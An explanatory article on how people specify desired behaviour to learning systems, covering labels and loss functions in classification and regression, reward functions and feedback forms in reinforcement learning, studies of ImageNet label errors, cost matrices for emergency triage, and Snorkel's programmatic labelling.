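# How people specify desired behaviour to learning systems: labels, judgements and reward functions in classification, regression and reinforcement learning

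## What a person must supply in classification, regression and reinforcement learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples or scores instead of having a programmer write out every step. It suits tasks that people cannot describe exactly. Hardly anyone could write down rules for telling a handwritten 4 from a handwritten 9, but a learning algorithm can produce a program that does it from a large collection of images labelled with the correct digit. A person must still specify which outputs are good, and how much they must specify depends heavily on the task.

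In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich sort tasks by what people can provide. People can't explain how they read handwriting, but they read it easily, so they can provide inputs paired with correct outputs. Learning from such pairs is called supervised learning, which includes classification and regression. Very few people can play chess at master level or run a national power grid efficiently, but people can score attempts at either, and reinforcement learning uses such scores to learn.

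### Three settings, with an everyday example of each

In classification, the output is one item from a fixed list of classes. For example, a post office sorting machine photographs a handwritten digit on an envelope and must output one of the ten digits. To train it, people look at several thousand photographs and label each one with the digit they see. A label can be any information a person attaches to a case, but it is usually the correct output for an input, as it is here.

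In regression, the output is a number on a continuous scale. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a bank that wants to use an applicant's age, income and credit history to predict how much it would gain or lose by issuing a credit card. The label for a past customer is the profit the bank made, which somebody can look up in the accounts.

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts and then receives a number that rates what it did. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in an area of poor coverage while watching the signal indicator. Each reading measures the reception at one spot but does not show where reception is better, so the caller has to keep moving and remember which spots had better reception.

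Most research on reinforcement learning concerns longer chains of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the learner can be in, and a probability distribution over starting states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
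- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an output or action in each situation, and may involve chance. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy. Its return is the sum of its rewards, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) and so on. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. The learner aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. In chess the state is the position on the board and the action is a move. The reward is 0 until the game ends, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

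### A table with a judgement in every cell

In all three settings, a person's judgements form a table with a row for every input x and a column for every possible output y. Each cell holds a judgement, J(x, y), of that output for that input. The judgement is either a score or a mark of right or wrong, coded as 1 or 0. In reinforcement learning, the rows are states and the columns are actions. A training input has complete labels when a person has given or implied a judgement for every cell in its row. Rows for inputs not seen in training are empty, and the learner has to generalise to them.

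For the sorting machine, each row has ten cells, one for each digit, and a single label fills them all. A person who labels an image "3" puts a 1 in the column for 3 and, probably without thinking about it, a 0 in each of the other nine. The zeros follow from the convention that each image has exactly one correct class. This convention holds for most envelopes, but it fits poorly when a digit could be read as either a 1 or a 7.

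A target number alone doesn't specify how bad each wrong prediction is. Suppose the bank made $120 on a customer. The label makes 120 the perfect prediction, but it doesn't determine whether 100 is a worse prediction than 135. A person must also supply a loss function, a formula for how bad an output is, given the label. The usual choice in regression is squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and target. Under squared error, predicting 100 has a loss of 400 and predicting 135 has a loss of 225, so 135 is the better prediction. A bank more worried about overestimates could instead count three points for every dollar too high and one for every dollar too low. Predicting 100 then has a loss of 20 and predicting 135 has a loss of 45, so 100 is the better prediction.

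Choosing between two standard loss functions can change what the program predicts. Suppose three applicants submit identical information, so the program must give them the same prediction, and the bank later makes $0, $0 and $300 on them. Squared error is smallest when the prediction is $100, the mean of the three profits, while absolute error (the size of the gap between prediction and profit) is smallest at $0, the median. Whoever picks the loss function therefore specifies part of the task, even if they accept a software package's default.

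In reinforcement learning, a person may write the reward function as a formula that covers every state and action, but the learner usually receives only its value for the action just taken. When a chess program castles, it observes what follows from castling, but not what would have followed from the other legal moves in that position.

In chess, the reward for a single move is nearly always 0, so it is a poor guide to the move's worth. A better guide is the expected return from making the move and then playing on. No person supplies that figure, so the learner has to estimate it from games it has finished.

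A learner's actions can also affect which inputs it sees. Envelopes arrive at the post office in the same mix whether the machine reads them well or badly, but in chess each move helps to produce the next position. A beginner's games therefore pass through positions that a master's games never reach, and the relevant positions change as the policy improves. Data about outputs that the current learner produces is called on-policy data. A table of labels that people prepared in advance may contain very little of it.

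### Instruction and evaluation

These differences reflect whether feedback instructs the learner or evaluates its answer. Instructive feedback gives the correct output, whatever the learner answered. Evaluative feedback judges the learner's own answer, so it depends entirely on what that answer was. If the sorting machine reads a 1 as a 7, instructive feedback is "1", while evaluative feedback is "wrong", which leaves nine possible digits.

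When there are only two possible outputs, a judgement can tell the learner as much as a label, because if one output is wrong, the other must be right. This works only if the judgements are reliable. Suppose two actions succeed 10% and 20% of the time. Most trials fail whichever action is chosen, so a learner that treated each failure as evidence for the other action would keep switching between them and never settle on the better one.

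A score of 7 out of 10 for an action doesn't show whether that action is the best or the worst available. Barto and Dietterich give the example of someone looking for a name in a telephone directory, who can stop on finding it without checking the other entries, whereas finding the better of two alternatives requires examining both. Reinforcement learning therefore has to include exploration, which means deliberately trying actions that may turn out badly, and has to balance exploration against using what already works. A supervised learner given a full row of data doesn't face this trade-off.

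Any supervised task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task, but the reverse is not true in general. To convert a supervised task, the designer turns small losses into large rewards, although Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do this because the resulting problem is harder. Defining an action's loss as its regret, the best obtainable reward minus the reward received, does not make the reverse conversion possible, because computing the regret requires knowing the best action, and anyone who knows that does not need the loss. In terms of the table, a person who has a full row can reveal it one cell at a time, but nobody can fill in a row from one cell without knowing something more about the task.

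### What one piece of human input fills in

Many tasks have more than one correct output. A theorem has many valid proofs, a specification has many programs that meet it, and a chess position may have several winning moves. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples and studies what a learner can do with three forms of input. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical model of learning from a finite number of examples.) A person may reveal the whole set of correct outputs. They may demonstrate one acceptable output, which gives no direct information about the others. Or they may judge an output that the learner proposes and say only whether it is right. This last form is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that pays out only on the lever somebody pulls.

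A toy task makes the difference visible. Asked to name an even number from 1 to 6, a learner faces a row of six cells, and the three forms of input fill it like this:

| What the person supplies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set of correct outputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One demonstration, "4" | ? | ? | ? | 1 | ? | ? |
| "Wrong", when the learner proposes 3 | ? | ? | 0 | ? | ? | ? |

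Writing "4" in this task is the same act as writing "3" beside a photograph of an envelope in the post office. The "3" fills the whole row because people can assume that there is only one correct answer. They can't assume that in this task, so the "4" fills only one cell.

Hanneke and colleagues show how much the blank cells can harm learning. They construct a family of tasks with three possible outputs. In all but one of the tasks, output 1 is correct for every input, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the input. In the remaining task, 2 and 3 are correct for every input and 1 never is. The full set of correct outputs for a single input, or a single right-or-wrong verdict on output 1, is enough for a learner to find a constant answer that is always right. But if a demonstrator happens never to show output 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s in either kind of task. However many such demonstrations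 it gets, a learner that answers 1 risks being wrong every time, and one that answers 2 or 3 may be guessing on every new input.

That example is deliberately extreme, but even where demonstrations suffice, a learner may need many of them. Hanneke and colleagues find that when at most ℓ of a finite set of outputs are correct for any input, halving the permitted error rate roughly doubles the number of whole sets a learner needs, but in the worst case multiplies the number of demonstrations by 2^ℓ. Their bound for right-or-wrong feedback grows with the number of columns, because a random proposal rarely tests any particular column. On continuous outputs, this form of feedback can fail altogether.

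People can also give a comparison, a judgement of which of two outputs is better. A comparison gives the order of the two outputs but no score for either. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of methods for making AI systems act as people intend, says comparisons are appealing because they are fast, since people can often rank two outputs that they would struggle to score precisely. It also repeats an example of what comparisons leave out. Option A always yields 1, while option B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 4. Someone who compares single outcomes prefers A 60% of the time, so a count of wins ranks A above B despite B's higher average.

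The choice among these forms often depends on what the person can provide. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that arrives in a new home and must learn where its owners keep things and which behaviours they dislike. The owners could demonstrate how they want something done or comment on what the robot does, but few could write a reward function for a tidy kitchen. Metz and colleagues remark that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Researchers therefore often fit a reward function, called a reward model, to people's judgements.

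### Counting the columns

How much any of this human input covers depends on how many columns the table has. The sorting machine's table has 10 columns, so a million photographs make ten million cells, and a million labels fill them all. A machine that reads all 95 printable ASCII characters needs 95 columns but no more labels, because one label still fills each row.

People cannot judge every reply a language model could write. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and 50,000 is a reasonable round figure for the size of its vocabulary. A reply of 50 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, then has 50,000^50 possible forms, or about 10^235. If eight billion people each judged one reply per second for a hundred years, they would get through fewer than one in 10^215 of the cells in a single row.

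Nearly all of those replies are gibberish, but there are still far too many correct ones for a person to list them and let zeros stand for the rest, as with the digits. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that one mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions, which differ in approach, wording, spacing and punctuation.

Judging the reply token by token does not shrink the table either. Each step has only 50,000 columns, but the rows must include every partial reply that could precede it, and for the last token alone there are 50,000^49 of these. Joshi and colleagues prefer to treat the whole reply as one action, partly because a reward typically arrives only at the end.

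Physical movement gives even larger numbers. If a robot arm has seven joints with 100 settings each, one decision has 100^7, or 10^14, possible outcomes, and a task that takes 200 decisions has 10^2800 action sequences. Even 100 settings per joint is coarse. Metz and colleagues write actions as vectors of real numbers, and a real-valued output has uncountably many possible values, so not even an infinite list could include them all. The bank's profit forecast is also real-valued, but this causes no trouble because a target and a loss function determine the judgement at every point on the scale, so nobody has to judge the points one at a time.

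In the wide tables, a rule has to fill the cells that people cannot. Such a rule is a labelling function, a procedure that can label or judge any case and so replaces a stored table of labels. A reward function is a labelling function that assigns a number to what the learner did. *AI Alignment* describes one for a simulated robot that must learn to move forward, with terms for staying in a healthy state, forward movement, economy of effort and the force of its contacts. A person writes those four terms once, and the formula then scores any movement the robot makes. Joshi and colleagues use a reward function r(x, y) over questions and answers, which is the same as the table J(x, y). They suggest thinking of it as a neural network that takes a question and an answer as input and outputs a number. If the network has N parameters of 32 bits each, 32N bits determine every cell of the table.

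## ImageNet: labelling photographs with a thousand classes

Naming the object in a photograph looks like one of the easiest tasks to label completely, because the classes form a fixed list and most people recognise a dog or a bridge at a glance. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) presented a database of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy. From 2010 a yearly contest used a part of this database with 1,000 classes, and researchers usually mean this part when they say ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of this part since 2012 as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most published accuracy figures come from the validation images.

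### From search query to label

The builders first chose 1,000 classes. No class includes another, so the list has 120 dog breeds but no class "dog".

They then searched the web for candidate images of each class. For the class "whippet", they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidates per class on average. The class whose query had found an image became that image's proposed label.

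Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then checked the candidate images. They saw a set of candidates for one class, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every image that contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged them to include images in which the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

Finally, the builders combined the votes. Workers disagreed more about some classes than others, so for each class at least ten people voted on a sample of images. The builders used these votes to estimate how likely an image was to show the class after fewer votes. Two yes votes and no dissent meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A third yes vote raised the figure for Burmese cats to 90%. For the remaining images, the builders collected votes until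 the estimate passed a set threshold.

The labels were very accurate by the builders' own checks. Deng and colleagues had a separate group verify a sample of classes and found 99.7% of the images correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five errors, which is the same accuracy.

### One cell in a thousand

The table of judgements for ImageNet's training set has 1.28 billion cells, a thousand for each image. In each row, workers judged the cell for the class in the search query. The other 999 cells hold zeros only because the contest gave each image a single label and counted every other class as wrong. This convention suits handwritten digits better than photographs, because a photograph of a desk, for example, may well show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are three ImageNet classes.

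Asking annotators about every class for every image would have cost far more. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports a cost of $24,000 for repeating the crowdsourcing stage with one annotator per image. At that rate, asking about all thousand classes would cost about $24 million, or $240 million with ten annotators per question. The contest's organisers faced this problem in a companion task, where programs had to find every object belonging to any of 200 classes. They calculated that asking about each class separately for 60,000 images would take 80 times as much effort as giving 150,000 images one label each.

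The organisers avoided this problem by arranging the questions in a hierarchy. Workers first answered general questions, such as whether the image contained an animal. A "no" marked every kind of animal on the list as absent, while a "yes" led to narrower questions. This produced a complete set of labels, most of them inferred from the general answers, but the organisers found that writing unambiguous questions took a surprisingly long time.

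Each photograph in the thousand-class task kept a single label, but the contest loosened the scoring. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine from the image which of the two the label names. The contest therefore let a program give five answers and counted it correct if any of them matched the label. Under this measure, called top-5 accuracy, a program that names the apple first can still be counted correct, but so can one that makes wrong guesses about an image with only one object. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first answer.

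### Asking about the other classes

Checking one class at a time has another weakness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. A worker who sees a small terrier under one breed's name has little reason to reject the label without knowing that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds.

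To measure the effect, they took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image, they combined the existing label with the top five predictions from each of ten classifiers, which gave about 14 possible labels. They first asked workers about each possible label separately, as the original builders had done. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. The researchers then showed the most popular labels together to new workers, who had to choose one label for each object and identify the main object. This time, workers accepted substantially fewer labels.

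More than a fifth of the images, 2,156 of them, contained objects from two or more classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one ImageNet had labelled. For example, a search for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, finds photographs of soldiers, in which people tend to see the military uniform first. Classifiers still label many of these photographs "pickelhaube", probably because they have learned which of the two labels such pictures usually get.

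Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set, using classifiers to choose which classes people would judge for each image. They began with 19 classifiers and picked six whose combined proposals covered nearly all the correct labels, at an average of 7.4 proposals per image. If all six classifiers agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five people judged each proposed class, answering yes or no if they were at least 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model then combined their answers, giving less weight to raters who seemed to make more mistakes.

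The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, while 3,163 images had no label. People had now considered several columns for each disputed image, but the rest of the row was still zero by default. The researchers tested their proposals against 256 images labelled by five computer vision experts, and the proposals covered 97.1% of the experts' labels. But the experts had also chosen from classifiers' proposals, so the test could not reveal a class that all 19 classifiers had missed.

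Scored against the new labels, the original ImageNet labels were right 90.02% of the time. Two classifiers did slightly better, at 90.55% and 90.54%, even though both were trained on ImageNet's original labels. The classifiers matched the old labels partly by learning the biases of the labelling procedure. For example, images labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a program that picked one of the correct classes at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. The best classifiers matched it 71% of the time.

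Beyer and colleagues also made two changes to how a classifier learns from single labels. The usual loss function makes a classifier's thousand probabilities add up to 1, so raising one class means lowering others. They replaced it with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They also removed the roughly 10% of training images whose label conflicted with a strong classifier's predictions. After very long training, ResNet-50, a standard network, reached 78.5% accuracy on the original validation labels with both changes and 75.9% without them.

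### How many of the labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, an algorithm compared the validation labels with a classifier's predictions and flagged 5,440 as possible errors. Five workers then saw each flagged image with the given label and the algorithm's suggestion, and said whether it showed one, both or neither. The researchers counted 2,916 labels as errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. Most workers preferred the suggested class in 1,428 of these cases and saw neither class in 293. In another 597 most saw both, so the given label was correct but incomplete. No answer had a majority in the remaining 598. Nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged, so the count probably misses some errors. Across the ten test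 sets, the average error rate was at least 3.3%.

The newest relabelling is much more thorough. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to go through all 50,000 validation images and mark every object from the thousand classes that a person would notice straight away. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the classes. The annotators traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that it showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake.

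The four checks give very different error rates:

| Check | Images people examined | What they looked for | Original labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 test images | Errors in the given label | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged images | The given class and one suggested class | 5.8% of the validation set |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 validation images | Any of the 1,000 classes | About 12% |
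| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 validation images | Several proposed classes | 15.7% of the validation set |

The organisers drew the validation and test images at random from one collection, so the choice of images can't explain the gap between 0.3% and 12%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. People looking for a whippet in a photograph of a similar dog tend to say they see one, and they have less reason to doubt it if nobody mentions the similar breed. The 15.7% figure comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which also counts the 3,163 images without any label as errors.

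The relabellings are not final either. Guo found that the two full relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The remaining 14% is a larger share than Volkov and colleagues consider mislabelled. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators re-examined images where their labels differed from those of the language model GPT-4o. Without knowing the source of each label, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases.

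Someone also has to choose which objects a complete set of labels should cover. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every visible object, but this made the labels depend on how far each annotator zoomed in. They switched to objects that stand out on first viewing, though people still differ over which ones do.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

In classification, as in regression, labels alone don't determine how bad each mistake is. Top-1 accuracy counts mistaking a whippet for a greyhound the same as mistaking it for a container ship. Treating mistakes equally matters little when sorting holiday photographs, but a great deal in emergency department triage, where hospital staff sort arriving patients by urgency. If they underestimate a patient's urgency, treatment may come too late. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk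 Conditions* cites estimates that some tears in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, kill 0.5% to 2% of patients for each hour after symptoms begin. Overestimating urgency also does harm, because it takes staff away from sicker patients.

A person can specify such differences in a cost matrix, which gives a cost C(i, j) for choosing decision j when the true class is i. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the rule that the decision with the lowest expected cost should be chosen. For a patient with recorded symptoms x, the expected cost of decision j is the sum of P(i | x) × C(i, j) over all classes i, where P(i | x) is the probability that the patient belongs to class i.

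Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 10% chance of being an emergency, a 30% chance of being urgent and a 60% chance of having a minor complaint. With costs invented for this example, the calculation looks like this:

| True class | Probability | Treat now | See within an hour | Let wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Urgent | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Minor | 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
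| **Expected cost** | | **3.0** | **2.6** | **13.0** |

For example, letting the patient wait has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.60 × 0 = 13. Although the complaint is most likely minor, waiting is by far the worst decision, and the best is to see the patient within an hour. If the chance of an emergency rose to 15% and the chance of a minor complaint fell to 55%, the best decision would be to treat the patient now, with an expected loss of 2.8, compared with 3.55 for seeing the patient within an hour.

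The costs in the matrix need to be chosen as carefully as the labels. Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of a minor complaint, a 4% chance of being urgent and a 1% chance of being an emergency. With these costs, the program would still choose to have the patient seen within an hour, because that has an expected cost of 1.15, compared with 1.40 for waiting. A hospital that found this too cautious could raise the cost of seeing a minor case within an hour from 1 to 2, which would give waiting the lower expected cost. The rule also relies on the classifier's probabilities, so a program that badly underestimates the chance of an emergency will make bad choices with any sensible matrix.

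A cost matrix for ImageNet would have a million entries, too many to write by hand. The contest's organisers tried a formula that set the penalty for a mistake by how far up the WordNet hierarchy one must go to find a category containing both the correct class and the predicted one. Confusing two breeds of dog therefore drew a smaller penalty than confusing a dog with a container ship. This measure ranked the contest entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 accuracy, so the organisers dropped it and kept top-5.

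### One set of labels, any number of models

Because the penalties for errors are separate from the labels, two hospitals with different priorities can use the same labelled patient records. The labels are also separate from the models, so a computer can score whichever class a new classifier chooses by looking it up in the table. Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the 50,000 validation images, which produced more than five million answers that nobody had to judge individually. Beyer and colleagues could likewise score AlexNet, a network from 2012, on labels that people made eight years later. If people had only marked AlexNet's own answers right or wrong, those marks would have been much less useful for scoring later models.

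This reuse works only for answers on the class list. Language models that accept images answer in free text, and even when a prompt lists all thousand classes, they sometimes give a name that isn't on it. Kisel and colleagues note that earlier studies counted all such answers as wrong. They instead matched each one to the listed class closest in meaning, which raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%.

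Errors in the labels also affect the measured accuracy of every model tested on them, but not equally. Volkov and colleagues found that their new labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained only 0.05 points. The old labels had made the gap between the two models look larger than it was.

Researchers have also built harder tests by collecting the images that existing classifiers get wrong. This method also collects labelling errors, because a classifier that answers correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong. There were 1,892 validation images that all 66 classifiers in one of Guo's groups got wrong. Of those with a settled relabelling, 61% had a wrong original label. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among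 the accepted answers.

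## Snorkel: writing programs that label text

Many text tasks have only a few possible outputs but far too many inputs for people to label. In one project with Stanford's hospital, a team needed to find where clinicians' notes recorded pain in a particular part of a patient's body. The notes contained 225,607 candidate mentions, each needing a yes or a no. At ten seconds per label, labelling them all would take more than 600 hours. The labellers would also need medical training, and if the team redefined the classes halfway through, they might have to start again.

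*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed that experts write programs to label data. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented software for the whole process. Experts write the programs, a statistical model combines the programs' outputs into one probability per item, and a classifier learns from those probabilities.

### Programs that vote or abstain

A labelling function in Snorkel is usually a few lines of code that take one item and either vote for a class or abstain. One example task in Snorkel is deciding whether a sentence in a medical abstract says that a chemical causes a disease. A simple function for this task looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes yes if the chemical comes first and no if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word isn't there. This rule easily makes mistakes, such as voting yes on "we found no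 evidence that aspirin causes asthma".

Another function looks up the pair in a database of chemicals and their effects, and votes yes if the database lists the chemical as a cause of the disease. A third votes no if the database lists the chemical as a treatment. Existing classifiers can also serve as labelling functions. So can individual crowd workers, since each worker labels some items and skips others. For the chemical task, the researchers wrote 33 functions to label 8,272 pairs of chemicals and diseases.

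### Estimating accuracy without true labels

The functions often contradict each other. Data programming resolves the conflicts by giving more weight to the functions it estimates to be more accurate, whereas a majority vote would count an inaccurate function as heavily as a reliable one. Measuring accuracy normally requires true labels, which nobody has yet, so a statistical model called a label model estimates it from how often the functions agree.

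The simplest label model assumes that the two classes are equally common, that each function is equally accurate on both classes, and that the functions' errors are independent given the true class. Under the last assumption, among items of the same class, an error by one function makes an error by another neither more nor less likely.

Two functions with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, the agreement rate is 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%. One agreement rate isn't enough to calculate two unknown accuracies, but three functions give three agreement rates for three unknowns.

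Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve these equations directly. They rescale each accuracy to a = 2p − 1, so that a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect function scores 1. The product a₁a₂ then equals the two functions' agreement rate minus their disagreement rate. Suppose functions A and B agree on 66% of items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. The three products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's score:

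a² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64

So A scores 0.8, which is an accuracy of 0.9. The same steps give 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C.

Accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so the method must also assume that the functions are better than chance on average. The original version of data programming searches for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. This takes more computation but relies on the same information.

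### Weighing the votes

Suppose A votes yes on a new item while B and C vote no. The majority says no. A label model instead gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds that the function is right, and adds up the weights for yes and against it:

| Function | Accuracy | Vote | Effect on the log-odds of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | +2.197 |
| B | 0.7 | No | −0.847 |
| C | 0.6 | No | −0.405 |
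| **Total** | | | **+0.945** |

Log-odds of 0.945 correspond to a 72% chance of yes, so the most accurate function outweighs the other two. A direct calculation confirms this. If the true class is yes, these three votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If it is no, they have a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The first probability is 72% of their sum. If B and C were each 80% accurate, the log-odds would be −0.575, and the more likely class would be no.

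Weighting makes little difference when most items receive only one vote, because there are few conflicts to settle. It also makes little difference when every item receives a great many votes, because the majority of independent, better-than-chance functions is then nearly always right. Ratner and colleagues expect the largest gains between these extremes.

### Training a classifier on the probabilities

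The last step is to train an ordinary classifier. For an item with a 72% chance of yes, the training loss is 0.72 times the loss if the answer is yes plus 0.28 times the loss if it is no, the same averaging the triage example used for costs. Confident labels therefore influence the classifier more than doubtful ones.

The classifier is useful because it can label items that no function covers. One abstract contained the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." All 33 functions abstained on it, but the trained classifier correctly identified magnesium as the reported cause of the disease. It had presumably learned from other wording that tends to appear alongside the phrases in the rules.

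The classifier can use different data from the functions. In a project on chest X-rays, the functions read radiologists' reports, and the classifier learned to recognise abnormalities from the images alone. It ranked a random abnormal image above a random normal one 72% of the time, compared with 76% for a classifier trained on hand labels.

Snorkel's text results use the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's yes answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On the chemical task, a classifier trained with Snorkel scored 45.3 out of 100, close to the 47.3 of one trained on hand labels. One trained on labels from the database alone scored only 29.4. More unlabelled text can also raise the score without further work on the functions. The journal version of *Snorkel* reports that going from 100 to 50,000 documents raised the score on the hospital notes by 8.1 points.

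Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, extra unlabelled data reduces error at the same rate as extra hand-labelled data does in ordinary supervised learning. One condition is that the functions' votes contain all the information the text gives about the class. Real text is unlikely to meet this condition exactly. In the magnesium sentence, for example, no function voted, but the answer was still clear from the wording.

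### A day of programming against a day of labelling

To test whether newcomers could use the method, the Snorkel team ran a one-day workshop for 15 biomedical researchers who could program in Python. The participants wrote functions to find pairs of people whom news articles describe as married. They had seven hours of teaching and practice, including 2.5 hours to write the functions, and a small set of labelled examples for checking them. One participant declined to write any, which left 14 to score. These 14 wrote a median of ten functions each, with a median length of two lines.

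The researchers simulated a second group, one that labelled by hand, using labels they had already bought from crowd workers. The crowd workers took about ten seconds per label, or about 2,500 labels in a seven-hour day, so the researchers drew 15 random samples of 2,500 labels and trained a classifier on each.

| | Mean F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' functions | 30.4 | 12.0 | 48.7 |
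| 2,500 hand labels | 20.9 | 11.7 | 29.5 |

Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the classifiers trained on hand labels. One reason may be that about 8% of the pairs were married couples, so 2,500 hand labels included only about 200 positive examples, while the functions could label the whole collection. The weakest participants tended to write functions that rarely gave negative labels. The Snorkel team's own functions scored 54.2, the same as the full set of hand labels, so skill at writing rules mattered.

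Ratner and colleagues also report that participants built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling. This figure matches seven hours divided by 2.5, which leaves out the time spent on teaching. The comparison of scores is fairer because each method got a full day. Still, the study was small and covered a single task, and people who can't program might do much worse.

### How many hand labels do as well

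Later classifiers need far fewer hand labels, probably because they start from language models already trained on large amounts of text. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested five ways of learning from such quick-to-produce but error-prone labels on eight datasets. All five relied on a set of correct labels for choices such as when to stop training. Without that set, the trained classifiers did no better than the error-prone labels themselves. With more than about ten correct labels per class, training on them directly usually worked better. On a two-class task, that is just over 20 labels, or about four minutes' work at ten seconds each.

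Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the older test datasets were too easy. They measured how many hand labels were needed for hand labels alone to do as well as the same labels plus programs. On four of six older datasets, this took fewer than 200 labels. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 classes and product reviews into 31, it took more than 1,000. On a third, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, hand labels alone still did worse when all 200 available labels were used.

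The results of the two studies are closer than their titles suggest. A thousand labels across 77 classes is about 13 per class, not far above the ten that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient for most of their tasks. Providing a thousand labels is still a burden for experts, and the total grows with the number of classes.

The advantage of the programs also shrinks as hand labels accumulate. Zhang and colleagues measured this on a task that sorts relations between chemicals and proteins into ten classes:

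| Hand labels | Accuracy with hand labels only | Accuracy with programs and hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| 401 | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| 1,607 | 81.6% | 82.0% |

For this task, the researchers had improved an older set of functions with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. The accuracy of the functions' combined votes rose from 55% to 63%, and the number of hand labels needed to match their F1 score doubled from about 800 to about 1,600. Weighting the votes mattered less. Snorkel's developers had found that training on weighted labels improved scores by an average of 5.81% over training on an unweighted average of the votes. In the newer tests, however, a plain majority vote did about as well as the best of three label models, and usually better than the method of Fu and colleagues.

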